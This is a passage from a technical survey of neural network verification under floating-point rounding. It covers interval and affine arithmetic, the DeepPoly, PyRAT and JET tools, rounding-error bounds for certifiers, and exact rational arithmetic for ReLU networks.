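The example's final scores are s + t + 1 and t, where s and t are outputs of ReLUs. DeepPoly's intervals for the scores, [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], overlap, so comparing them is not enough to tell which score is higher. The margin between the scores is s + 1, which is at least 1 because a ReLU's output is never negative. Verifiers therefore compute bounds on the margin instead of comparing the scores' intervals.

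The tightest straight-sided enclosure of a ReLU needs two lower bounds, 0 and x. DeepPoly keeps only one, to stop the number of expressions from multiplying in later layers. On the network with h₁ and h₂, this choice gives [−0.9, 1.1], which is wider than the affine result. Singh and colleagues nevertheless report that DeepPoly is more precise than DeepZ in their experiments, especially for larger regions.

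### Splitting the region

When the bounds include the threshold, a verifier can use branch and bound, which divides the region and checks each part separately. If the decision is the same on every part, it holds for the whole region.

In the example, splitting at x = 0 fixes the state of both ReLUs. On [0, 1], h₁ is exactly x and h₂ is zero, so affine arithmetic computes x − 0 − x + 0.1, where the noise symbols cancel and leave 0.1, up to rounding. The other half gives the same result, which settles the decision. Plain intervals still give [−0.9, 1.1] on each half because they do not track how the ReLU outputs depend on x. They give a positive lower bound only on pieces narrower than 0.1, so repeated halving must produce 32 pieces, and each extra input dimension can multiply that number.

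PyRAT can split either the inputs or the ReLUs. To split a ReLU, it analyzes the network twice, once assuming the ReLU is active and once assuming it is inactive. Lemesle and colleagues compared the two kinds of splitting on ACAS-Xu, a set of small networks that give aircraft collision-avoidance advice, and on a 2.5-million-parameter network for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. One ACAS-Xu property is a threshold decision over a region of inputs. If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500.

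The table gives results for 186 ACAS-Xu properties and 100 CIFAR-100 images. The last three rows use constrained affine forms, which add the conditions that a ReLU's output is at least zero and at least as large as its input. PyRAT found counterexamples for the properties that appear in neither column.

| Method | ACAS-Xu: proved | ACAS-Xu: undecided | CIFAR-100: proved | CIFAR-100: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
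| Affine forms | 4 | 169 | 0 | 88 |
| Constrained affine forms | 42 | 131 | 8 | 80 |
| With splits on inputs | 138 | 1 | 8 | 80 |
| With splits on ReLUs | 83 | 61 | 32 | 56 |

Splitting the input region works well for ACAS-Xu networks because they have only five inputs. CIFAR-100 images have more than 3,000 input values, and splitting their input region proved nothing new in over two hours of total computing time.

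Lemesle and colleagues call ReLU splitting complete because the affine forms describe the network exactly once the state of every ReLU is known. With rounded arithmetic, however, splitting the ReLUs may never settle the decision if the margin is smaller than the width that rounding adds, though repeating the evaluation at higher precision might.

### Regions that intervals cannot certify

Training can make a network easier to analyze, but Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that even for three points on a line, no network makes plain intervals sufficient if the certificates must extend all the way to the decision boundaries.

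Mirman and colleagues consider a ReLU network that must give a negative score at −2 and 2 and a positive score at 0. They require that interval arithmetic can certify the network around each point at every radius below 1, the largest radius at which the regions do not overlap. Such a network would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity its score would be zero at −1 and 1. They prove that whenever a ReLU network gives the same value at two different points, the bounds computed for some smaller interval strictly between them include that value. The bounds for some interval inside (−1, 1) therefore include zero, so interval arithmetic cannot certify a positive score there.

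A network can be robust even when interval arithmetic cannot prove it. For example, the network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which computes 1 − |x|, classifies the region around 0 correctly at every radius below 1. On [−0.9, 0.9], its smallest score is 0.1, but each ReLU has the interval [0, 0.9], so interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. Interval arithmetic can certify this network only for radii below 0.5.

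Networks with one hidden layer face a limit even when the required radius is smaller. For points placed 2 apart with alternating labels, interval arithmetic cannot certify any such network at radius α if there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points. At radius 0.5, certification is impossible with nine or more points, even though robust one-hidden-layer networks exist for any number of points.

These theorems assume exact real arithmetic, so better rounding cannot remove the limits they prove. But the three-point theorem doesn't rule out deeper networks that intervals can certify at radius 0.99, and both theorems cover only a single interval evaluation without splitting. For 1 − |x| on [−0.9, 0.9], splitting at zero gives the correct lower bound of 0.1, and so does affine arithmetic without a split.

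### Rounding in DeepZ, DeepPoly and PyRAT

Affine forms and symbolic bounds need more care with rounding than plain intervals, because their coefficients are rounded too. For a ReLU with inputs between −1 and 2, DeepZ's formula gives a slope of 2/3, which has no exact binary representation. If the verifier rounded this slope to the nearest floating-point number, the band might no longer contain the whole graph of the ReLU.

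DeepZ stores each coefficient as a small interval and rounds the interval's endpoints outward. It also adds error terms because floating-point addition is not associative. Singh and colleagues claim that DeepZ is sound under floating-point arithmetic and different rounding modes, so their claim covers the deployed network as well as the same network computed in real arithmetic. The claim holds for the deployed network only if the error terms are large enough for that network's number format and order of operations.

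DeepZ could still handle fairly large networks with this precaution. Singh and colleagues tested it on an MNIST network with 88,500 hidden units, which they had trained with a method designed to make certification easier. They verified robustness at radius 0.1 for 97% of the test properties, taking 133 seconds on average. On a smaller network trained the same way, the verified share fell from 97% at radius 0.1 to 37% at radius 0.3.

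Singh and colleagues also claim floating-point soundness for DeepPoly, which uses directed rounding too. GPUPoly, a version for graphics processors (GPUs), also rounds outward, which loses some precision when it uses float32.

Lemesle and colleagues make a narrower claim for PyRAT's sound mode, promising only that the result encloses the network's outputs in real arithmetic. This mode rounds every operation in the most pessimistic direction. They discuss one exception: for networks that compute mostly with 8-bit integers, PyRAT also represents the rounding in the few remaining floating-point operations.

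The sound mode runs only on a CPU, and users can switch it off for speed. On a GPU, PyRAT relies on PyTorch and cannot control the rounding direction, so its bounds have no rounding guarantee for either the real-arithmetic or the deployed network. This affects the CIFAR-100 results in the table, which Lemesle and colleagues obtained on a GPU. The 32 proofs may well be correct, but rounding could have invalidated any of them.

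Finding the exact bounds of a constrained affine form requires solving a linear program. Commercial solvers round without giving guarantees, as the false certificates from MIPVerify showed. PyRAT instead uses a dual formula that gives each constraint a nonnegative multiplier. Any such multipliers give a valid lower bound, so an ordinary optimizer can choose them, and its rounding errors affect only how tight the bound is. Only the final evaluation of the formula needs outward rounding.

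### Outward rounding on a GPU

*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, July 2026) presents JET, a solver that uses intervals with outward rounding on both CPUs and GPUs. The intervals enclose the values the network would compute in real arithmetic.

JET assumes that the property is false and looks for a contradiction. It treats each operation as an equation and uses it in both directions. For a = b + c, for example, it derives bounds on a from those on b and c, and bounds on b from those on a and c. If some interval becomes empty, no violation exists in that region. Otherwise JET tests the region's midpoint as a possible counterexample and splits the widest input interval. It leaves a region undecided once the widths have shrunk to 10^-6.

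Working backward can recover information that a single forward pass loses. In the network with h₁ and h₂, a violation would mean y ≤ 0, so h₁ − h₂ − x would be at most −0.1. Since h₁ − h₂ is at least −1, x must be at least −0.9. This lowers the upper bound on h₂ to 0.9, which raises the lower bound on x to −0.8. After about fifteen such rounds no values of x remain, so intervals prove the decision without splitting. But each round narrows the range of x by only about the margin, so with a constant of 0.000001 in place of 0.1, the same argument would take more than a million rounds.

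So far JET has had only a preliminary test, on nine networks with a single hidden layer and a limit of five minutes each. It found counterexamples for two and ran out of time on the other seven. JET completed no proofs, so the test gives little evidence that the method can certify decisions in practice. PyRAT's sound CPU mode proved one property and timed out on eight. Tsao and Talbot attribute the timeouts to the time spent constantly switching rounding modes.

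On the two networks with counterexamples, PyRAT's GPU version and some configurations of α,β-CROWN wrongly reported the property as proved. Tsao and Talbot blame floating-point errors, which is plausible, but their experiment does not isolate the cause. PyRAT's CPU version timed out on both networks, so there is no sound result for a step-by-step comparison. Tsao and Talbot had also switched off the initial search for counterexamples, which might have caught the false proofs in normal use.

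### The sign of a network over regions of space

In one computer graphics application, the threshold decision is the main output. A neural implicit surface is a network that takes a position in space and returns a number, usually negative inside an object and positive outside. The surface is the set of points where the network returns zero. Sharp and Jacobson (2022), in *Spelunking the Deep*, bound the network's output over whole boxes of space to determine its sign there. Their procedure returns positive, negative or unknown for each box, and a program can split an unknown box and try again.

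In a comparison of several kinds of arithmetic, plain intervals were almost useless. For a three-dimensional box, they required only 2.3 times as much computation as an ordinary evaluation, while full affine arithmetic required 96 times as much. But the boxes that affine arithmetic could settle typically had more than 3,000 times the volume of those that intervals could settle.

Much of the computation comes from new noise symbols. In a network with eight layers of 32 neurons, the nonlinear operations add 224 of them before the final layer, and each requires extra multiplications. Sharp and Jacobson reduce this work by replacing several symbols with one new symbol, whose coefficient is the sum of the absolute values of the old coefficients. The bounds remain valid, but the merged terms can no longer cancel in later operations. A version that keeps only the symbols from the original inputs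 was the fastest for finding where a ray of light meets a surface, and plain intervals took 34 times as long.

Classifying a large box as a whole can save a lot of computation. For one shape, Sharp and Jacobson divided space into boxes that were inside the shape, outside it or close to its surface in 0.61 seconds. Evaluating the network on an equally fine grid of 5.3 billion points took 193 seconds. They stopped splitting boxes near the surface at a tolerance of 0.001, for shapes scaled to fit a sphere of radius 1, so the position of the surface remains uncertain by up to that amount.

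Sharp and Jacobson's accuracy guarantee does not cover rounding. Their program runs on a GPU without outward rounding, and they state that they do not address errors from inexact floating-point arithmetic. When they tested a million random regions, no sampled value fell outside the computed bounds by more than a floating-point tolerance. An error that small hardly matters for drawing pictures. But a "positive" result cannot prove a threshold decision, even for the real-arithmetic network, unless the bounds are computed with outward rounding.

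## Comparing the margin with a bound on rounding error

Another approach, which takes less computation than carrying intervals through the network, is to run the network once in ordinary arithmetic and separately compute an upper bound E on the total rounding error. As before, m is the real-arithmetic margin and m̂ is the computed one. Since they differ by at most E, m̂ > E proves that m is positive, and m̂ < −E proves that m is negative. If −E ≤ m̂ ≤ E, the sign of m is undecided.

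The test itself takes one comparison. The work lies in finding an E that is proven and still small enough to be useful.

### The error in one weighted sum

The derivation starts from a model of a single operation. With rounding to nearest and no overflow,

fl(x op y) = (x op y)(1 + δ) + η, with |δ| ≤ u and |η| ≤ a.

The first section introduced the relative error δ. The absolute error η matters only for products and quotients very close to zero, and it is always zero for additions and subtractions. Its absolute value is at most a, which is half the smallest positive number in the format, or 2^-150 in float32. The examples below leave out η because it is far too small to affect them.

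In a weighted sum of n products, each product picks up one factor 1 + δ from its multiplication and another from every addition it passes through. *TAO* (2025), a paper on verifying floating-point networks, writes out this expansion for terms added from left to right, where the earliest terms pass through the most additions. But no order can send a product through more than n − 1 additions, so each product collects at most n factors in total. Together they change it by a relative amount of at most

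γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1.

Adding up the changes gives the bound

|m̂ − m| ≤ γₙ · (|w₁z₁| + … + |wₙzₙ|),

which holds for every summation order. *Spec2Weights* (2026) applies a bound of this kind to float32 layers, with or without fused multiply-add, an instruction that computes a product and a sum with a single rounding. Textbooks often use the simpler and slightly larger nu/(1 − nu) for γₙ, but that formula works only if nu is less than 1. Murray keeps the exact form, which is valid for any n and u.

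Take a sum with 784 products, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, and suppose their absolute values add up to 50.

| Format | γ₇₈₄ | Error bound | Computed margin 0.01 | Computed margin 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 8.7 · 10^-14 | 4.4 · 10^-12 | decided | decided |
| float32 | 4.7 · 10^-5 | 0.0023 | decided | undecided |
| float16 | 0.47 | 23 | undecided | undecided |

The float16 bound is almost half the sum of the absolute products, so it could establish the sign of a margin only if there were very little cancellation among the products. The textbook formula would give an even larger bound, 31.

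The bound stays valid when large terms cancel because it depends on the absolute values of the products rather than their sum. For 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 in float32, the absolute values add up to about 2^25 and the bound is about 6. Whether the computed sum is 0 or 1, it is smaller than the bound, so the check can't settle the decision.

If the computed margin exceeds E, the real-arithmetic network makes the same decision. A second machine that adds in a different order can be off by up to E in the opposite direction, so the computed margin must exceed 2E to guarantee the same decision on both machines. In the float32 example, a margin of 0.003 proves that the real-arithmetic margin is positive, but ruling out a negative result on another machine requires a margin above 0.0047.

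### Carrying the error through the layers

After the first layer, the inputs to each weighted sum already contain errors. Murray bounds the difference between a layer's outputs in floating-point and in real arithmetic, measured as the Euclidean length of the vector of differences. Write D_l for this bound after layer l. It follows the recurrence

D_l = α_l · D_(l−1) + β_l, with D₀ = 0.

The starting value is zero because the network receives an input that its format can represent exactly. The factor α_l limits how much the layer can magnify the errors that reach it, and β_l limits the new rounding errors that it adds. For a ReLU layer without biases they are, apart from the negligible underflow term,

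α_l = ‖W‖ + κ·‖|W|‖ and β_l = κ·‖|W|‖·r_(l−1).

Here ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. The matrix |W| has the same entries without their minus signs, and the bound uses its norm because rounding errors grow with the absolute values of the products. The factor κ = γₙ + u(1 + γₙ) is slightly larger than γₙ because it also covers the rounding error from adding the bias. The term r_(l−1) is an upper limit on the length of the layer's correct input vector. The ReLU does not increase the bound, because a computer evaluates max(0, x) exactly and the function never moves two numbers further apart.

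In an invented example, the input has length 10. The first layer has 784 inputs, ‖W‖ = 1.5 and ‖|W|‖ = 8, so in float32 it adds an error of at most 0.0037, and its correct output has length at most 15. The second layer has 128 inputs, ‖W‖ = 1.5 and ‖|W|‖ = 5. It can magnify the first layer's error to 0.0056 and add about 0.0006, which gives D₂ = 0.0062. In float16 the bound is already useless after one layer, because D₁ is 37, more than twice the greatest possible length of the correct output.

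To cover a region of radius ε around x, the recurrence starts with r₀ = ‖x‖ + ε instead of ‖x‖. The resulting D_l holds for every input in the region. Once the norms are computed, the recurrence takes only a few multiplications per layer.

### Ruling out overflow

The error model fails if any result overflows, so Murray has to rule out overflow for every input in the region. This includes the partial sums of a weighted sum, which can overflow even when the final value would not. In float16, 40,000 + 40,000 − 40,000 overflows at the first addition, although the correct total is within range.

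The sum of the absolute products, 120,000 in this example, is at least as large as any partial sum in any order, before rounding. Let S be a bound on this sum that holds for every neuron in the layer. Murray obtains it by multiplying the length of the longest row of W by r_(l−1) + D_(l−1), a limit on the length of the layer's computed input. Apart from another tiny underflow term, the layer passes if

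S·(1 + γₙ) + (largest absolute bias) < largest finite value of the format,

and if no single product can exceed that value either. The check can fail for a network that would never overflow in practice, but it cannot pass for one that does.

The overflow check for layer l uses the error bound D_(l−1), which is valid only if no overflow occurs in the earlier layers. Checking the layers in order keeps the argument from being circular. The first check needs only the weights and r₀. If it passes, D₁ is valid and can be used in the check for the second layer, and so on.

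### From one input to a region

At the last layer, the recurrence gives a bound E on the error in the margin between two classes. Unlike in the earlier layers, the main term for inherited error uses the difference between the two classes' weight rows, because most of that error can cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. The new rounding errors in the two scores are independent and need not cancel, so their term uses the sum of the rows' absolute values.

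Now let x be the input to certify and x′ any other input within distance ε. As before, L limits how fast the real-arithmetic margin can change. Murray links the two computed margins in three steps:

1. m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E_ball, by the error bound for the whole region.
2. m(x′) ≥ m(x) − L·ε, by the Lipschitz constant.
3. m(x) ≥ m̂(x) − E_centre, by the error bound at x alone.

Combining them shows that m̂(x′) is positive for every x′ if

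m̂(x) − L·ε − (E_centre + E_ball) > 0.

For a classifier, this must hold for each rival class. For example, if the computed margin is 2 and L·ε is 1.5, the certifier accepts x when the two error bounds add up to less than 0.5.

The certificate applies the Lipschitz constant L only to the real-arithmetic margin and accounts for each switch between real and floating-point arithmetic with a fixed error bound. A Lipschitz constant for the floating-point network itself can be far too large to be useful, because rounding makes the output change in steps. In float32, the sum 1 + x rounds to 1 when x is 2^-24, and to 1 + 2^-23 when x is the next larger float32 number. These inputs differ by only 2^-47, so the output changes about 17 million times as much as the input, whereas the Lipschitz constant of the exact function 1 + x is 1. With a constant of 17 million and a radius ε of 0.3, L·ε would be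 about 5 million, and no realistic margin could pass.

### Measuring the error with a float64 run

The recurrence uses the worst-case rounding error at every layer, so it can greatly overstate the error for a particular input. Before deployment, a developer can measure that error by running the network a second time in float64, which represents float32 weights exactly.

Suppose the last hidden layer's outputs in the float32 and float64 runs are a distance of 0.0001 apart. The recurrence also bounds the float64 run's rounding error, and this bound is roughly 2^29 times smaller than the float32 bound because the unit roundoff is smaller by that factor. Adding the float64 bound to 0.0001 gives a proven limit on the float32 error at that layer, which can replace D in E_centre.

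Measurements at x can tighten E_ball, although they cannot give it directly because it must also cover untested inputs. They help because β_l grows with r_(l−1), and the product of spectral norms usually makes r much larger than the lengths of the vectors that occur in practice. Murray replaces r with the sum of the length measured in float64, the most that a change of ε in the input could add, and the float64 error bound. The resulting bound still holds throughout the region.

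### What the guarantee cost on six networks

Murray tested the certificate on six float32 networks. Three came from his search for counterexamples. Of the others, one was for HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset with 28 measurements per event and two classes, and two were for EMNIST, which extends MNIST to letters. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each version certified as robust, including those the network misclassified.

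| Network | Radius | Real arithmetic assumed | Float32, worst-case bounds | Float32, with float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS, width 1,024 | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

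On most of these networks, accounting for rounding removes few certificates. On the CIFAR-10 network it removes more than half, and using the measurements restores about half of those. The missing certificates may still be true, but the error bound was too large to prove them for the deployed network.

Murray attributes the loss on CIFAR-10 to the length of the input vector relative to the radius. Rounding errors grow with this length, which averages 29.2 for CIFAR-10 and 10.6 for the 62-class EMNIST task, while L·ε shrinks with the radius. On average, the allowance for rounding is 109% of L·ε on CIFAR-10 and 8% on EMNIST. The size of the network does not explain the loss, since the EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses only 1.16 percentage points. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because CIFAR-10 images also have more input values (3,072 instead of 784), which makes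 γₙ about four times larger in the first layer.

On HIGGS networks, the loss rose with width, from 0.42 percentage points with hidden layers of 128 neurons to 5.93 points with 1,024 neurons. With measurement, the loss was at most 1.4 points.

In float64, the certificate lost nothing on any network. In float16, it certified no inputs, with or without measurements, and the program rejected the CIFAR-10 network because nu was 1.5 in its first layer. For float16, the theory assumes that the computer rounds every addition to float16. Many accelerators multiply float16 numbers but add the products in float32, which should allow a much smaller bound. Murray leaves that case to future work.

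The certificate also rejected every input for the three networks whose weights he had altered to enlarge rounding errors. Some of those inputs may well have been robust, but a bound that covers such large errors cannot separate them from those that were not.

### The comparison with GPUPoly

GPUPoly, the version of DeepPoly that runs on graphics processors, also accounts for rounding in the deployed network. Murray ran it on his five image networks and compared the tools by verified accuracy. This is the percentage of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the tool certifies.

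| Network | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, float32 with measurements | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, modified for float32 | GPUPoly, original float32 mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
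| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

GPUPoly's original float32 mode runs the analysis itself in float32. Its outward rounding accumulates over the layers, and on four networks the mode proves almost nothing. Murray thought this was an unfair comparison, so he built a version that analyzes the network in float64 and widens each product by the rounding error of a float32 multiplication. This version doesn't account for rounding in the network's float32 additions, so it is not sound for the float32 network, and its figures are higher than a fully sound version of the same analysis would achieve.

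The two tools also certify different regions. Murray's is a ball, which limits the Euclidean distance from the input, and GPUPoly's is a box, which limits the change to each pixel separately. Murray chose boxes that fit inside the balls, which made GPUPoly's task easier. But the training method for all of these networks keeps the global Lipschitz constant small, which suits Murray's certifier.

For these reasons, comparing each tool with its own real-arithmetic result shows the effect of rounding better than comparing the tools with each other. With measurements, Murray's certifier keeps at least 98.3% of its verified accuracy on four networks and 76.6% on CIFAR-10. The modified GPUPoly keeps 99.6% on MNIST but between 1.3% and 70% elsewhere. He attributes the difference to the allowance GPUPoly adds to every product in its analysis, which compounds with depth and width, whereas his method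 subtracts a single error term from the final margin. On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly's more precise analysis gives it the higher verified accuracy in real arithmetic, but Murray's certifier has the higher verified accuracy once rounding is included.

Murray's certifier was also faster. It took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor, while the modified GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU. His times exclude a one-off calculation of the spectral norms, which took 5 to 91 seconds for each image network.

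Murray proved his theorems in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but trust in an individual certificate also depends on the certifier, which is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. He developed both the proofs and the certifier with the help of generative AI. The Python code has no check comparable to Rocq's, although its real-arithmetic part reproduces the results of Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier.

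The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks. The theorems also allow other activation functions that a computer evaluates without rounding, but not sigmoid or tanh. The software that runs the deployed network must also follow the error model. TensorFlow doesn't, because it replaces very small float32 results with zero, so Murray ran the networks in his experiments with a plain NumPy program. He also derives larger error terms that cover such replacements, but has not checked that extension in Rocq.

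### Rounding as a change to the weights

The bound for a weighted sum can also be read as a bound on changes to the weights. The computed sum is the exact sum for slightly different weights, because rounding multiplies each term wᵢzᵢ by a factor close to 1. For 784 float32 terms, no weight has to change by more than 0.005%. The backward error is the smallest relative change in the weights that reproduces the computed result.

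Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, extend this to whole networks. Their theorem states that the computed output is the exact output of a network whose weights in each layer differ from the originals by a relative amount of at most about

(n + ℓ/c)·u,

where n is the number of inputs to the layer. The term ℓ/c accounts for the activation function, so the analysis includes tanh, which Murray's theorems exclude. The library computes the activation with a relative error of up to ℓu; for tanh, the experiments gave ℓ = 2. The condition number c is the relative change in the function's output divided by a small relative change in its input. Where tanh flattens out, c is close to zero and the bound becomes very large, because only a big change to the weights could reproduce even a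 small error in the output.

Even a backward error that few people would worry about, such as a 0.005% change to a trained weight, does not settle a threshold decision, because the nearby network may put the input on the other side of the threshold. To estimate the resulting error in the output, Beuzeville and colleagues multiply the backward error by the condition number of the whole network, which measures how much the output changes in response to small relative changes in the weights and input. This product is a good estimate, but it bounds the output error only to first order because it ignores the effect of small changes multiplied by each other. A proof would also have to bound that effect.

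### Errors neuron by neuron

Murray's recurrence summarizes each layer's errors in one number. El Arar, Filip and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, instead bound the relative error of every neuron separately. The main quantity is the condition number of its weighted sum,

(|w₁z₁| + … + |wₙzₙ|) / |w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ|.

The condition number of a weighted sum equals 1 if all the products have the same sign and grows as they cancel. If the absolute products sum to 50 and the total is 0.01, the condition number is 5,000. Multiplying it by γ₇₈₄ for float32 gives a relative error of at most 0.23. A relative error below 1 cannot change a number's sign, so checking that the bound is below 1 is equivalent to the earlier test. The first-order bound on a neuron's relative error is the sum of the relative error of this layer's arithmetic and the largest relative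 error from the previous layer, multiplied by the condition numbers of the weighted sum and the activation function, plus the activation's own rounding error.

El Arar and colleagues use this to reduce computation. Their algorithm first computes a whole layer in an 8-bit floating-point format, estimates every neuron's condition number, and recomputes only the sensitive neurons in float16. They tested it on networks with three, five and eight layers for MNIST and Fashion MNIST. With ReLU, more than 75% of the weighted sums were negative, so the activation set them to zero and their errors mostly didn't matter. The algorithm recomputed less than a quarter of the sums and could match the accuracy of a network run entirely in float16. If 8-bit arithmetic uses half the resources of float16 arithmetic, this saves at least a quarter of the resources. With tanh, one setting recomputed about 30% of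 the sums and saved 20%, but it was less accurate than float16.

These savings come without a guarantee for any individual decision. Computing the exact condition numbers would take too much computation, so the algorithm replaces the numerator with a constant and takes the denominator from the 8-bit result. If a sum is slightly positive but comes out negative in 8 bits, the algorithm treats the neuron as safely switched off and never recomputes it. El Arar and colleagues saw a few such cases and expected little effect on accuracy. That is reasonable for average accuracy over a test set, but a single such neuron could reverse a close decision.

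This analysis and that of Beuzeville and colleagues both consider one input at a time and assume no overflow. Their bounds could certify a region only if they held for every input in it, as Murray's do.

### Why a probabilistic bound is not a guarantee

The worst case behind γₙ requires almost every rounding error to push in the same direction. If the errors behave like independent random numbers with an average of zero, they partly cancel, and their total grows with √n instead of n. Beuzeville and colleagues use a slightly weaker assumption, that the expected value of each error is zero whatever the earlier errors were. They then replace nu with roughly λ√n·u, where λ is a number that the user chooses. For a single product of n error factors, this holds with a probability of at least

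1 − 2·exp(−λ²/2).

For n = 784, √n is 28. With λ = 5, the bound in the float32 example falls from 0.0023 to 0.0004, and the computed margin of 0.001 now passes. The stated probability of failure is less than 1 in 100,000.

A whole network needs a larger λ, because the theorem adds up the failure probabilities for all its weights. For one network in the experiments, which had 897,000 weights, λ has to be about 6.2 to keep the total probability of failure below 1%. The bound for the first layer is then about 4.5 times smaller than the worst case, instead of 28 times smaller. The experiments used λ = 1, following earlier work, but at that value the formula gives a probability below zero, so the theorem provides no guarantee.

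The plots are still useful as a description of typical errors. Beuzeville and colleagues compared float32 results with float64 ones, on random networks and on networks trained for Fashion MNIST, using ten test images at each stage of training. The √n bound followed the errors almost exactly for random weights and inputs that were all positive, but it was too pessimistic for the trained networks. A further bound, which does not grow with n, came much closer. It assumes that the weights and inputs are also independent random numbers and that the weights average zero.

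But rounding to nearest is deterministic, so running the program again with the same input, format and order of operations repeats the same errors. Those errors can all have the same sign. For example, adding 1 to 2^24 in float32 gives 2^24 again after rounding, so 784 such additions in a row produce an error of 784. The worst-case bound is also about 784, but the probabilistic bound with λ = 5 is only 140.

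The probability therefore describes a model of rounding that a particular network and input may not fit. The problem is worse for a decision about a region of inputs, because the decision must hold for the least favourable input in the region, and an attacker can search for that input or choose weights that produce it. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the average error is zero, satisfies the assumption. The probability then describes the actual random choices made during a run, but the deployed network can give different answers to the same input, and each run still has some chance of a wrong decision.

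## Exact rational arithmetic for piecewise-linear networks

When the margin of a decision is smaller than the bound on the rounding error, a program can still settle the decision for many networks by computing the margin exactly. Every finite floating-point number is an integer times a power of two, so it is rational. Adding, subtracting or multiplying rational numbers gives another rational number, and a ReLU just returns the larger of its input and zero. A program that can store integers of any length can therefore compute the margin of a ReLU network exactly and read off its sign. The order in which it adds the terms does not affect the result.

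The same approach works for other piecewise-linear networks, whose output is a linear function on each of finitely many pieces of the input space. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, needs only comparisons. Average pooling over nine values divides by 9, which still gives a rational number. The approach does not work for sigmoid or tanh because their values are generally irrational.

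### The smallest possible margin

Exact evaluation also detects ties, because it computes a zero margin as exactly zero. Interval arithmetic can detect them too if it is given a separation bound, which is a positive lower bound on the absolute value of any nonzero margin.

For float32 networks, the bound follows from the spacing of the numbers. Every finite float32 number is a whole multiple of 2^-149, the smallest positive one. The product of a weight and an input is therefore a multiple of 2^-298. So is every bias, since 2^-149 is itself a multiple of 2^-298, and a ReLU either keeps a value or replaces it with zero. Each further layer multiplies by another weight and adds 149 to the negative exponent. After L weighted layers, every score is a multiple of 2^(−149(L+1)), and so is the difference between two scores or between a score and a float32 threshold. A nonzero margin m therefore satisfies

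|m| ≥ 2^(−149(L+1)).

With three layers, the bound is 2^-596, or about 4·10^-180. No larger bound holds for all float32 networks, because a chain of single neurons whose weights and input all equal 2^-149 has exactly this margin.

If an interval containing the margin of a three-layer network lies strictly between −2^-596 and 2^-596, the decision is a tie, because the margin is a multiple of 2^-596 and must therefore be zero. A program can start with moderate precision and increase it until the interval either excludes zero or falls within this range. Most inputs need little extra precision, and only ties and extremely close decisions need all of it.

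The actual weights often give a much larger bound. Float32 numbers with absolute value at least 2^-10 (about 0.001) are multiples of 2^-33, and those with absolute value at least 1/255 are multiples of 2^-31. If all nonzero weights and biases of a three-layer network are at least 2^-10 in absolute value, and all nonzero inputs are at least 1/255, two different scores differ by at least 2^-130, or about 7·10^-40.

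The certifier by Leino and colleagues mishandled ties. It was supposed to exclude the winning score before checking the rival classes, but it excluded every score equal to the winning one. When all the scores were tied, no rival remained, so the program certified the input at any radius. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks by searching for images whose scores were all zero.

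### How long the numbers get

Exact numbers grow longer with every layer. A float32 weight is a multiple of 2^-149 and smaller than 2^128 in absolute value, so multiplying by it can add up to 277 bits. Summing 1,024 products adds about 10 more. Weights between 2^-10 and 1 in absolute value need only 33 bits, so each layer adds about 43, including the summation. After eight such layers, a 31-bit input has become a score of about 375 bits, whereas a float32 number has 24 bits of precision.

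The length of the numbers is thus proportional to the depth, and multiplying a long number by a short weight takes time proportional to that length. For layers of equal width, doubling the depth therefore roughly quadruples the total work. Powers of two in the denominators also help, because a program can add such fractions by shifting digits. With arbitrary fractions, the denominators can grow quickly. For example, 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 has a denominator of 105.

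### Exact margins and the deployed network

The exact sign is the sign for the network evaluated in real arithmetic, and the deployed network can give a different answer. In the chain of neurons with weights of 2^-149, the exact margin is positive, but the deployed network rounds the first product to zero and produces a tie.

An exact margin can still guarantee the deployed network's decision if it is greater than a bound E on that network's rounding error, because the deployed network's margin must then be positive. A margin computed in floating point on another machine would have to exceed 2E, because it has its own rounding error.

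### Linear constraints and Farkas certificates

To check a decision over a region, a program has to solve equations and inequalities instead of evaluating a formula. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, writes them out for each activation pattern, which records which ReLUs are active. If s is a ReLU's input and z its output, an active ReLU satisfies s ≥ 0 and z = s, and an inactive one satisfies s ≤ 0 and z = 0. The constraints also include the weighted sums, the limits of the region and the condition that the margin violates the claim. If no pattern's constraints can be satisfied, the decision holds over the whole region.

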